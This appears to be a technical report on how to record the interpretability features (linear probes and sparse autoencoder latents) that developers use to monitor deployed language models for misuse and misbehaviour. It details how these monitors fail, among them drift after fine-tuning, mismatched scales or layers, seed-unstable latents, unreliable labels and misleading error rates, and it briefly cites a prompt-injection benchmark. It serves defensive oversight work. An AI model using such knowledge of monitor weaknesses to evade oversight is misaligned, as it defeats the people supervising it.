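# Records for interpretability features used to monitor deployed AI models

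## What a monitoring feature is and what its record is for

A monitoring feature is a small calculation that turns a language model's internal numbers into a score while the model runs. When the score passes a set level, the monitor flags the request, and the operator can block it, send it to a slower check or refer it to a person. Developers use these features to catch misuse, such as a user seeking help with a cyberattack, and misbehaviour by the model itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google runs them on its Gemini models. OpenAI also uses them.

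The main attraction of monitoring features is their low cost. Kramár and colleagues point out that having a second language model read every conversation can double the bill. A monitoring feature adds only a little arithmetic, because it uses internal numbers that the monitored model already computes. Patel and Wang (2024) made an early case for the method in *Activation Monitoring*, finding simple monitors of this kind competitive with strong text classifiers. The two kinds of monitor made uncorrelated errors, which is a reason to run both.

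A feature's numbers, however, are meaningful only for one model, at one place inside that model, with the text prepared in one way. A feature record is the document, with its attached files, that provides this context: what the feature is, where it came from, what evidence supports it and where it stops working.

### Activations, layers and hook points

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. In most current models, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, so "the residual stream after layer 20" refers to a specific place in the model. Such a place is called a hook point because programmers can attach code there to copy the numbers out.

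Identifying exactly where a measurement was taken requires several details. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of what a model's activations hold just before it answers, specifies the model (Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters), the exact revision of its published files, the 16-bit number format, and the chat template, which is the standard set of markers that turns a conversation into one stream of text. It also specifies the token, which is the last one of the prompt. At that token, the software captured 62 lists of 5,376 numbers, or about 333,000 numbers per prompt. These include the final layer's output both before and after the model's last rescaling step, so "the final layer" would not have identified which numbers the study used.

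### From an activation to a flag

The simplest monitoring feature is a linear probe. Call the activation x, a list of d numbers. The probe has a list w of d weights and one further number b, and its score is

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b.

For example, a toy model might have three numbers per token, with x = (2, 1, 1), w = (0.5, −1, 2) and b = −1. The score s is then 1 − 1 + 2 − 1 = 1. Many developers then map the score to a value between 0 and 1 with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which here gives 0.73. The monitor raises a flag if the threshold is 0.7 but not if it is 0.8.

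To set the weights, a developer collects texts already labelled harmful or harmless, runs the model on them, stores the activations, and adjusts w and b until the harmful texts score high and the harmless ones low. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it.

A prompt has many tokens, each with its own activation, so the probe also needs a rule for combining the token scores into one score. The linear probe that Kramár and colleagues describe averages them, while other designs take the highest. This choice can change whether a prompt is flagged. For example, if ten tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.94 and the maximum is 5. With a threshold of 0 on the raw score, the same w and b flag the prompt if the probe uses the maximum but not if it uses the average.

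The other common kind of feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to represent each activation using a few active units from a large set, and then to reconstruct the activation from them. Because only a few units may be active at once, some of them come to respond to things a person can recognise, such as a language or a topic. Each unit is called a latent, and how strongly it is active on a token can serve as a score, like a probe's output. A probe's developer decides what it should separate before training it, whereas a person or another model labels a latent after training by looking at the texts that activate it most.

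### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 100 harmful and 900 harmless cases, with these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor misses, here 20 of 100, or 20%. Recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, here 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but usually lowers recall too, so neither number is very informative without the other and the threshold used for both.

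Both rates also leave out how common harm is. In the test, 80 of the 125 flags are on harmful requests. In traffic where one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests contain 100 harmful ones. The same monitor would catch 80 of those and also flag 49,995 harmless requests, so about one flag in 626 would be right. The error rates are the same as in the test, but a review team that could handle the test's share of false flags would be overwhelmed.

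### What a bare vector leaves out

Someone who receives only a file containing w, a list of 5,376 numbers, cannot run the feature, does not know what it detects or how often it errs, and would not notice if it stopped working. A record should give that person enough information to reproduce the feature, interpret it, judge its accuracy, and retire it when it stops working.

To reproduce a score, the stranger needs the model, the hook point, the offset b, the combining rule and any preparation of the activations. For example, the probes that Khatri (2026) tested in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* first rescale each activation with statistics from the training data, and without those statistics the weights give wrong scores. Khatri mainly tested whether the serving software also matters. He trained 768 probes on three open models and ran them under different batch sizes (how many requests the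 server handles together) and different number formats. When a probe read the same prompt in two such set-ups, only 0.076% of its verdicts changed. Verdicts changed more often for monitors that read the model's own output. In one common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size led the model to generate different tokens in a quarter of cases by the twentieth token, and across the set-ups 12.9% of verdicts changed where the tokens had diverged. Another 16-bit format overflowed in one of the three models and produced no usable numbers in its deeper layers. The tasks were film-review sentiment and spam, so the rates may not carry over to misuse, but they support Khatri's advice to state the serving configuration beside any result.

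To interpret the score, a reader needs to know what it is supposed to track. A probe's labelled examples are the closest thing it has to a definition. A probe trained on "harmful" prompts detects whatever its labellers marked as harmful, along with anything that happened to correlate with it in the examples. For a latent, the reader first needs to know exactly which one the record refers to. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, identifies each latent by the model, the source of the autoencoder and the index, because the same index in another autoencoder refers to an unrelated unit. The study describes its labels as brief aids to interpretation, not definitive names. If a record gives a label without the examples behind it, readers have to take the label on trust.

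A developer judging a monitor often gets a single summary number, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows that a monitor can have a high AUROC and still fail to raise alarms on harmful cases. One of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an AI agent reads, and gave the agent ten attempts at each case. When Gao set the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction. Gao had decided in advance to require at least 40 such cases and therefore labels the test as having too little support, though the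 monitor would have caught only 5% of cases even if there had been two more and it had caught both.

The same work describes two further ways a reported error rate can mislead. First, if a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each check and makes ten checks during one harmless task, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, provided the checks are independent. A record therefore has to state whether its 5% is per token, per message or per task. Second, the test set may be too small. To set a threshold and be 95% confident that no more than 5% of harmless cases will exceed it, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05. One of Gao's four test settings had only 23, so the procedure set no threshold there.

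Retirement is the job that developers are most likely to neglect, because a stale probe gives no sign of failure. When a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new examples), the activations usually keep their length and the layers keep their numbers, so the old w still fits and returns scores. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes on two open models, updated the models in twelve ways and tested the probes again. After fine-tuning, the area under the curve (the same measure as AUROC) fell by 0.05 or more in 43 to 54% of the tests, depending on the method. After quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits, it fell by that much in only 1 to 3% of the tests. Probes for personal information degraded most and probes for refusal least.

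Retraining on the updated model recovered most of the loss, which suggests the signal had moved rather than vanished. In a separate set of tests, Duan repaired every probe that needed it by realigning the activations, without new labels. The two models had only 2 and 7 billion parameters, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the largest production models. Still, the record should name the exact version of the model, list the changes that call for revalidation, and keep the test set needed to do it.

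### Datasheets, model cards and the search for a template

The two founding proposals for written records in machine learning both date from 2018. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern et al., 2018) proposed a sheet for each dataset, modeled on the sheet of operating characteristics and test results that comes with every electronic component. Its questions cover why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is good for, how they distribute it, and who maintains it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed a card of one or two pages for each released model, with nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors (such as groups of people), metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

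A model card covers only part of what a probe's record needs. A probe is itself a small trained model, and Mitchell and colleagues meant their card to fit any trained model. One of their two worked examples is a detector of toxic comments, which is similar to a misuse monitor, and the card has a line for decision thresholds. But the toxicity detector takes text, which anyone can supply, while a probe takes the activations of another model. The card has no line for that model's revision, the hook point, the number format or the combining rule. It also lets developers omit most detail about training data when they cannot provide it, although the meaning of a probe's score depends mostly on that detail.

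A card for the monitored model is even less suitable as a record of a monitoring feature. It describes how the model performs its tasks, but one model may have many probes, each with its own error rates, and a developer can replace any of them without changing the card. The proposal for these cards includes interpretability only among optional extras.

Datasheets help document a probe's training examples, but a feature record needs more. Gebru and colleagues state that datasheets are not meant to track provenance or versions, or to prove what a dataset contains, and a feature record has to do all three. They also wanted people to fill in datasheets by hand, because the effort makes creators reflect. It is reasonable to write a feature's purpose and limits by hand, but nobody can reliably copy out a file hash or 5,376 weights, so software has to produce part of the record.

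Four searches of a preprint server and one of the wider web, up to October 2026, found no published template or standard specifically for features inside a model. The searches did not cover the websites of standards bodies, so one may exist there. They did find templates for related things. *Transparent AI* (2025) proposes a six-part report for whole interpretable models. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) proposes a card for methods that explain a model's outputs, and *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes one for the metrics used to grade such explanations. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) combines reporting on models, test runs and benchmarks in one format.

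The nearest match is an eight-field "Operational Validity Contract" that Gao drew up for activation monitors in the work on alarms. The fields are:

- the target, meaning the property or behaviour the score should track
- the information open to a monitor that cannot see activations
- the items that must not appear in both training and test data
- the moment at which the monitor reads the score
- the unit on which an alarm counts
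- the rival method used for comparison
- the data and rule that set the threshold
- the cost

Gao's contract covers how to judge a monitor better than anything in the older templates, and its target field helps with interpretation. It has no field for a latent's label, and the layer, combining rule and file hashes are in a separate list of checks. Gao presents the contract as a narrow statistical tool, not a general evaluation schema. The evidence did not reach the contract's highest level, a valid alarm policy, in any of the four settings.

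## Gemma Scope and SAELens: recording which model, which layer and how the feature was trained

Developers who publish sparse autoencoders (SAEs) already record much of what identifies a feature, because other people could not run the files without that information. The most complete public examples come from SAELens, Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope. SAELens is an open-source library for training and running SAEs, and its users publish a configuration file with each SAE. Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, on 19 December 2025. The original Gemma Scope, from 2024, covered Gemma 2. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Scope in the spring of 2026. All three were made for research, so they cover identity and training much better than thresholds or error rates.

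### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Suppose an SAE has M latents for activations x of n numbers each, with M much larger than n. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write its two steps, encoding and reconstruction, as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

The encoder, W_enc, has one row of n weights for each latent, so a latent's score before the activation function σ is w·x + b, the same formula as a linear probe's. The function σ then sets most scores to zero. The decoder, W_dec, has one column for each latent, which is that latent's direction. It adds up the directions of the active latents to produce x̂, an approximation of x.

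Three versions of σ are common. ReLU sets negative scores to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. TopK keeps the k highest scores on each token and sets the others to zero. JumpReLU, the version in Gemma Scope 2, keeps a score only if it exceeds a cut-off θ that training sets separately for each latent. A score of 0.3 stays 0.3 if θ is 0.2 and becomes 0 if θ is 0.5. This cut-off is part of the SAE and is separate from the threshold at which a monitor raises a flag.

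The activation function σ determines how much of the SAE an operator must keep. To run one JumpReLU latent, the operator needs one row of the encoder, one offset and one cut-off. Running one TopK latent requires the whole encoder, because the latent is set to zero unless its value is among the k highest. In the widest Qwen-Scope SAEs, the encoder has 131,072 rows of 2,048 weights, or about 268 million numbers.

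Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. In the second, ‖f(x)‖₀, or L0, is the number of active latents, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalises each one. McDougall and colleagues mostly use a variant that penalises the distance between L0 and a target, so an "L0 of 50" in Gemma Scope 2 is a target for the average number of active latents. A TopK SAE needs no such penalty, because k fixes the number on every token. Training rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction, so it does not guarantee a latent for misuse or any other danger that a developer wants to monitor.

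### The fields and the errors they prevent

SAELens's guide, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, includes a full sample configuration for a very small model that writes children's stories. The table below compares the guide with the Gemma Scope 2 paper and three sources on Qwen-Scope: the technical report, *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026); Qwen's model card for one group of SAEs; and an Alibaba Cloud announcement that gives the amount of training text.

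| Field | SAELens sample | Gemma Scope 2 paper | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | tiny-stories-1L-21M | Gemma 3 in five sizes, base and chat versions | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models |
| Model revision | Not set | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hook point | blocks.0.hook_mlp_out | Three places in every layer, counted from 0 | Residual stream of every layer, counted from 1 in the report and from 0 in the card |
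| Width (M) | 16,384 | 16k to 1m | 32K to 128K |
| Sparsity | Penalty of 5 on total activity | Target L0 of 10 to 150 | k of 50 or 100 |
| Training text | A named public dataset | Text like Gemma 3's pretraining data; for chat versions, replies to public prompts | 0.5 billion tokens of in-house pretraining data |
| Context length | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens, given for tests only | Not stated |
| Number format | float32 | Not stated | float32 in the card's code |
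| Normalisation | A named scaling method | One fixed scale, built into the released weights | None in the card's code |
| Seed | 42 | Extra seeds for some SAEs, values not stated | Not stated |
| Library version | Not set | Not stated | Not stated |

All three omit the model revision and the library version. Context length and seed are missing or incomplete in both company releases. Some settings that seem to be missing from Google's release may be documented in the 2024 release, since McDougall and colleagues describe a training setting in detail only where it differs from that earlier release. In that case, a reader needs both documents to reconstruct an SAE.

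**Model.** The name has to distinguish a base model, which has learned only to continue text, from the chat version that a company serves. Gemma Scope 2 has separate SAEs for the two versions of each model. The Qwen team trained on the base version for six of its seven models and on the chat version only for Qwen3.5-27B. The team advises on its card that using a base model's SAE on a later version is reasonable in most situations, and its demo has separate settings for the model behind the SAE and the model under study. A feature record also needs to name both models. Duan tested probes rather than latents, but found that they often weakened after fine-tuning, which is a reason to test a latent on the served model before relying on it. Recording the revision as well identifies which files were used if the publisher later replaces them under the same name.

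**Hook point.** Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B produces 2,048 numbers per token, so an SAE trained on one layer runs on another without raising an error. This mistake is easy to make because the technical report numbers the model's layers 1 to 48, while the card numbers them 0 to 47. An engineer who reads "layer 20" in the report and loads layer20.sae.pt gets the SAE for the next layer up. Two software libraries also name the same hook point differently, so the SAELens registry page *qwen3.5-27b* gives both names for each one, such as blocks.0.hook_resid_post and model.layers.0.

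A record for a *Gemma Scope 2* feature should specify where in the layer activations were read, as well as which layer. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* reads them at three places in each layer: the output of the attention heads (which move information between tokens) before its final transformation, the output of the MLP (which processes each token separately) after rescaling, and the residual stream after the MLP. The loading instructions warn that an SAE's identifier will not always be a hook point (the name of the place where activations are read), so a record should have separate fields for the identifier and the hook point.

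Width and sparsity, together with the model and layer, distinguish SAEs within a release, but publishers abbreviate them inconsistently. The Gemma Scope 2 paper lists a width of 256k, while *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the "262k-width" SAEs to most users. Both evidently mean 2¹⁸, or 262,144. The short name "15-qwenscope-res-64k", used on the *qwen3.5-9b* page of Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, is more seriously ambiguous. The Qwen team released two SAEs of that width for that layer, one with k = 50 and one with k = 100, and the name fits both.

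The Qwen files contain two weight matrices and two lists of offsets, but not k. An operator who copies a file out of its folder and assumes k = 50 when the developers trained with k = 100 will zero out every latent ranked 51st to 100th. A monitor on a weakly active latent would then miss cases, and the operator would see no error message.

The type of σ can also change between training and use. SAELens can train an SAE with BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents per token across a batch, so one token's latents can depend on the other tokens in the batch. In a production monitor, this could make one user's score depend on another user's request. SAELens avoids this by saving the trained SAE as a JumpReLU SAE, which has fixed cut-offs. A record should therefore give both the training method and the type of SAE saved in the file.

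**Training text and context length.** An SAE is unlikely to have a useful latent for something that its training text hardly contains. A developer using SAELens records the path of the training dataset. Outsiders can inspect the dataset if it is public, but they cannot search in-house data for examples of cyberattacks or retrain an SAE on it. Context length is the number of tokens in each training passage. If it was 256, the SAE was not trained on activations from late in a long conversation, and a developer who plans to monitor such conversations has to test the SAE on them separately.

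Developers also deliberately leave some activations out of SAE training. The Qwen team removed extremely large activations, which occurred most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a passage. Its account of the training doesn't include the cut-off for "extreme". A monitor that takes the highest score over all tokens could raise a false alarm on every request, because it would include that first token, on which the SAE has had little or no training. The record should list the tokens that the monitor should skip.

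**Number format and library version.** Khatri's tests, described above, show why a record should include the served model's number format. The SAE has its own format, and SAELens warns that SAEs often train poorly in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, for reasons its developers do not know. The library version matters because configuration files change. SAELens describes version 6 as a major update that removed old configuration options and required users to change their code. The piwheels package listing *sae-lens* dates version 6.0.0 to 14 July 2025 and shows three more versions in the following four days, so "version 6" does not identify a single release.

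Smaller publishers sometimes leave a page's machine-readable fields blank. The page for *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k50*, an SAE for Qwen3-8B, has a warning from the hosting site that its metadata is empty or missing. The text below the warning gives the layer, width, k, training text and month of training, and points to a separate configuration file. But a program that reads only the page's metadata could not identify the model the SAE belongs to.

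### A missing scale factor

Activations differ in size by orders of magnitude between layers, so developers often rescale them before training. McDougall and colleagues use one fixed scale for each SAE, then multiply it into the released weights so users can supply raw activations. This works because W(cx) + b = (cW)x + b, where c is the scale.

Other publishers leave the scaling to the user. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, a set of SAEs for programming text, stores the scale in each file. The collection *olmo 3 7b think saes* includes both SAEs for raw activations and SAEs that need each activation normalised first. The normalisation field records which kind each SAE is.

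Suppose a developer trains a ReLU SAE on activations multiplied by 0.1 and publishes the weights without incorporating that scale into them. On a harmless token, one latent's weights have a dot product of 12 with the raw activation, and the latent's offset is −0.9. With the scaling, the latent's value is 0.1 × 12 − 0.9 = 0.3. If the record omits the scale and the operator supplies the raw activation, the value is 12 − 0.9 = 11.1, and a monitor with a threshold of 1 wrongly flags the token.

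Raising the threshold tenfold does not correct the error, because the scale applies to the dot product, not the offset. A correct reading above 1 requires a raw dot product above 19, which corresponds to an unscaled reading above 18.1. A latent with a different offset would need a different correction. The error also makes the latent active too often, because without the scaling it activates once the raw dot product passes 0.9 instead of 9.

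The opposite mistake, applying the scale again when the developer has already built it into the weights, hides harmful cases. A harmful token with a raw dot product of 40 should give an activation of 4 − 0.9 = 3.1 and trigger the monitor. Scaling twice gives 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The record therefore has to give the scale and state whether the weights already include it.

Earlier SAELens checkpoints (copies of the SAE saved during training) apparently lacked the estimated scaling factor, since a copy of the changelog at Safety CLI lists saving it with each checkpoint as a new feature. A simple safeguard would be to record a short test sentence with the latent values that a correct set-up produces. The sample code on Qwen's card runs the model on "The capital of France is" and prints the active latents, but the card does not list the values that the user should see.

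### Same data, different seeds

The seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and in SAE training it determines the initial weights. Developers could treat it as a minor detail if every seed led to the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether different seeds do so in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs and changed only the random seed. The order of latents within an SAE is arbitrary, since shuffling the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns together leaves the reconstruction unchanged. They therefore could not match latents by number, and instead used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs every latent in one SAE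 with a different latent in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible.

Paulo and Belrose measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for two lists of weights that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They ran the pairing once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights, and counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents were shared. The share was 30% for a larger pair of SAEs on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

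Some of the missing latents were interpretable. For example, one SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well where it would be active. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words. Latents that recurred across more seeds had better labels on average, so a developer who chooses a clearly interpretable latent has a somewhat better than 42% chance of finding it again.

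How often features recur across seeds depends on how the SAE is designed and trained. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with longer training and less with wider SAEs, and they found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones. This helps explain why Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had reported a more reassuring result in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, where their training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier findings of over 90% overlap came from ReLU SAEs with fewer latents. Qwen-Scope uses TopK, the less stable type. Paulo and Belrose did not test JumpReLU SAEs, so their rates may not hold for Gemma Scope 2, but Google's extra seeds let outsiders measure the overlap for at least some of those SAEs.

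Later researchers disagree more about how much this instability matters than about whether it exists. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in similar form in another training run. Stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions, while unstable ones had little individual effect and responded mostly to rare surface patterns in the text. They also found that groups of unstable latents can cover the same small region of activation space from run to run, even though each run divides it differently.

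*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that two SAEs can behave alike without having reproducible features, so a developer cannot infer from an SAE's good performance that its features are stable. This matters less for reconstructing activations than for a monitor built on one latent, which depends on how a particular SAE divides activations into latents. A monitor for an uncommon kind of misuse may be especially vulnerable to this instability, because its developer will be looking for latents that are rarely active.

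An unrecorded seed has already complicated other research. Balagansky and colleagues matched latents between neighbouring layers using the 2024 Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind, in personal communication, that every SAE in that release had started from the same seed, and they concluded that the good matches probably depended on the shared seed. If the release notes had recorded the seed, readers could have considered that possibility from the start.

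A monitoring feature's latent index and label do not carry over even to a retrained copy of the same SAE. In the closest match Paulo and Belrose published, latent 1817 in one SAE and latent 66 in the other both responded to adverbs of frequency, such as "often". A developer who recorded "latent 1817, adverbs of frequency" and later retrained the SAE with a new seed would find something unrelated at 1817. Many latents have no counterpart in the retrained SAE, so no index in the new file would be correct for them.

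Even a careful description of the training may fit more than one file. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) identifies its Gemma Scope 2 SAEs by model, layer, hook point, width and "medium" sparsity, which is more than many users provide. But at certain layers, including those used in the paper, Google released SAEs trained from several seeds for one combination of width and sparsity, and a description of this kind would fit all of them. The record of a latent needs to include the repository, its revision, the file name and a hash to confirm that the file has not changed. The developer also has to keep the file itself, since retraining with the same settings but a different seed could produce an SAE without the latent that the monitor reads.

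## Neuronpedia's feature pages: activation statistics, examples and labels

A record has to describe what a latent responds to, as well as identify it exactly. Developers will often look for a description first on Neuronpedia, where visitors can search 50 million latents and other directions. Each has a page of statistics, example texts and labels. The pages are meant for exploring models, so before relying on one for a monitor, a developer needs to know which text the statistics come from, how the examples were selected and how the labels were produced.

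### One latent, field by field

Latent 11320 seems a natural candidate for detecting cyber misuse. It belongs to a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The main fields on its Neuronpedia page are:

| Field | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | Residual stream after layer 12, width 16k, average L0 of 82 | Google's release |
| Activation density | 0.308% | 36,864 passages of 128 tokens from the dataset pile-uncopyrighted |
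| Promoted tokens | "cybersecurity", "cyber", "hacker", "Malware" | Weights only, no text |
| Suppressed tokens | "NameInMap", "ArrayAdapter", "ArgsConstructor" | Weights only, no text |
| First label | References to security vulnerabilities, hacking and information safety | Written by gpt-4o-mini |
| Second label | Cybersecurity and hacking content, including fragments such as "OWASP" and "AppSensor" | Written by gpt-5-mini at a user's request |

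Neuronpedia's guide, *SAE Features*, explains that software can download each page's data and that visitors can run their own text through a latent. A developer can therefore try a few misuse prompts before building anything.

The activation function needs checking before anyone copies it into a record, because the page lists JumpReLU as the architecture but ReLU as the activation function. ReLU has no cut-off above zero, so an engineer who used it would find the latent active more often than it is in Google's SAE. The page also gives a context size of 1,024 tokens, but its statistics come from passages of only 128 tokens, so the density doesn't measure how often the latent is active late in a long conversation.

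**Density.** The sample has 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens, so a density of 0.308% means the feature is active on about 14,500 tokens. The share of passages containing an active token could be anywhere from 0.3%, if the active tokens filled 114 whole passages, to 39%, if each fell in a different passage. The density therefore doesn't determine how many passages a monitor would flag, even within this sample.

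The flag rate also depends on how strong the activations are, which a histogram of the scores would show. If the monitor's threshold is 10 and 90% of the 14,500 tokens score below it, the monitor would flag about 1,450 tokens. It would flag about 13,000 for a latent with the same density but 90% of its scores above 10. A record should contain the histogram's counts as well as the picture, because a reader needs them to work out how a different threshold would change the flag rate.

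The density can change when the traffic changes, even if the latent does not. The dataset pile-uncopyrighted is an edition of the Pile, a public mixture of web pages, papers, code and other text. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the latent is active on 5% of tokens in text about security and 0.1% of tokens elsewhere. A dataset with about 4.2% security text would give the page's density of 0.308%. If 30% of the text in a coding assistant concerned security, the density would be 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 1.57%, about five times as high.

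The extra activity also need not come from misuse. The second label mentions OWASP, a non-profit organisation that helps programmers secure their software, which suggests that the latent also responds to defensive work. A programmer fixing a vulnerability might activate it as strongly as someone exploiting one.

Densities from different pages are hard to compare for the same reason. A latent in Llama 3.1 8B with a similar label about anti-malware software has a density of 0.029% on Neuronpedia, a tenth of the figure for latent 11320. The model, the SAE and the dataset all differ, so the gap could have several causes. Some pages also identify the text poorly. For one SAE, Neuronpedia lists the dataset behind the statistics only as "Various".

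Chat data is closer to what many monitors read, and Neuronpedia uses it for a latent in the chat version of Gemma 3 27B. The sample is 238,145 passages of 512 tokens from two public collections of chatbot conversations. The page displays a density of 0.000%, but the latent could be active on up to about 600 of the sample's 122 million tokens and still round to that figure. The difference between none and 600 is important for a rare kind of misuse, so the record should give the number of active tokens.

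The lists of promoted and suppressed tokens show which next tokens the latent would make more or less likely. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) explains the calculation, which applies the model's last rescaling step to the latent's decoder direction and multiplies the result by the unembedding, the matrix that turns activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The calculation uses no example text, so traffic cannot change the lists.

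The promoted tokens for latent 11320 support its label. The evidence is more mixed for a latent in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, for which three models wrote three labels about deception or falsehood. Its promoted tokens on Neuronpedia include "lied" and "concealing", but the highest is "InputTagHelper", a term from web programming. Another latent, in the base version of that model, has a label about "deception or manipulation", but its promoted tokens are word beginnings such as "Squ", "sp" and "dis".

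Such a mismatch is a reason to check a label, but it does not prove the label wrong. Liu and Deng looked for latents whose top ten promoted tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and whose effect was concentrated on few tokens. On average across layers, only about a quarter of latents in the two Gemma 2 models qualified, and the share was lowest in the middle layers. The exact share depends on cut-offs they set partly by inspection. Many latents apparently respond to something in the input without promoting related words, and monitoring requires only the response to the input.

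### How a model writes a label

Labelling millions of latents by hand is impractical, so a language model usually writes the labels. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated in July 2024 that labelling and scoring 1.5 million latents for GPT-2 would cost \$1,300 with an open model, compared with about \$200,000 with earlier methods. The group also found that models and people wrote similar labels.

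The first label for latent 11320 came from a method that OpenAI developed for neurons. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* attributes the method to the paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. The labelling model receives activating passages as lists of tokens, each with a score, and summarises what the high-scoring tokens have in common. A newer method, described in Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, gives the model the token in each passage on which the latent activates most strongly, the 24 tokens around it and the ten tokens that the latent most promotes.

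The newer method's recent output includes some obvious failures. One feature is labelled "M". For another, the labelling model produced no final answer, and the site stored hundreds of words of its reasoning as the label. A developer would notice both failures immediately, but wrong labels that sound plausible are more dangerous. One latent in Gemma 2 9B has two labels on Neuronpedia, one about numeric values in technical specifications and the other about XML tags. Neither has a score, and someone who saw only one would have little reason to doubt it.

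Labels can also be too general. Meng and colleagues, who filtered Neuronpedia's labels before training a model on them, report that the labels vary substantially in reliability. One latent had the label "lasting, enduring, eternal states", although its strongest token was consistently "forever". A developer reading that label could wrongly expect the latent to detect "permanent" as well. A misuse monitor that relied on a latent with a similarly broad label could detect the word "malware" but miss a request for malware that avoids the word.

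### Detection, fuzzing and a worked score

A good label should let a reader predict where the latent is active. EleutherAI proposed two tests of this that use a language model as the reader. In a detection test, the model receives the label and several texts, and predicts which texts activate the latent. In a fuzzing test, each text has some tokens highlighted, and the model predicts whether they are the ones that activate the latent.

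Neuronpedia's version of fuzzing, *eleuther_fuzz*, uses 200 texts. It divides the activating texts into ten groups by activation strength, takes ten from each, and adds 100 texts on which the latent is inactive, with random tokens highlighted. The score is the average of the share of activating texts that the scoring model accepts and the share of inactive texts that it rejects.

Suppose the scoring model accepts 80 of the 100 activating texts and rejects 95 of the 100 inactive ones. The score is (0.80 + 0.95)/2 = 0.875. A scoring model that accepted everything would get 0.5. The average doesn't show where the errors are. The 80 accepted texts could include all 60 from the six strongest groups and only 20 of the 40 from the four weakest. If the monitor's threshold lies in the weak range, the label is right for only half of the activating texts in that range.

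The score depends even more on which inactive texts the test uses. A random text is usually about something unrelated, such as a recipe or a football match, so the scoring model would reject it under almost any label about hacking. If the test replaces the 100 random texts with 100 texts about computer security on which the latent is inactive, and the scoring model accepts 60 of them because they fit the label, the score falls to (0.80 + 0.40)/2 = 0.60. The latent and the label are the same, but the second test shows that the label is too broad.

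EleutherAI recognised this weakness and proposed taking harder cases from texts that activate other latents with similar decoder directions. In its own fuzzing test, the wrongly highlighted tokens were in activating texts, so the scoring model could not find the answer from the topic alone. The model did very badly on those texts, perhaps because the task was too hard for it. Neuronpedia's version places the random highlights in inactive texts, which makes the test easier. Fuzzing scores can therefore come from quite different tests, so a record should include the method, the scoring model and the sample.

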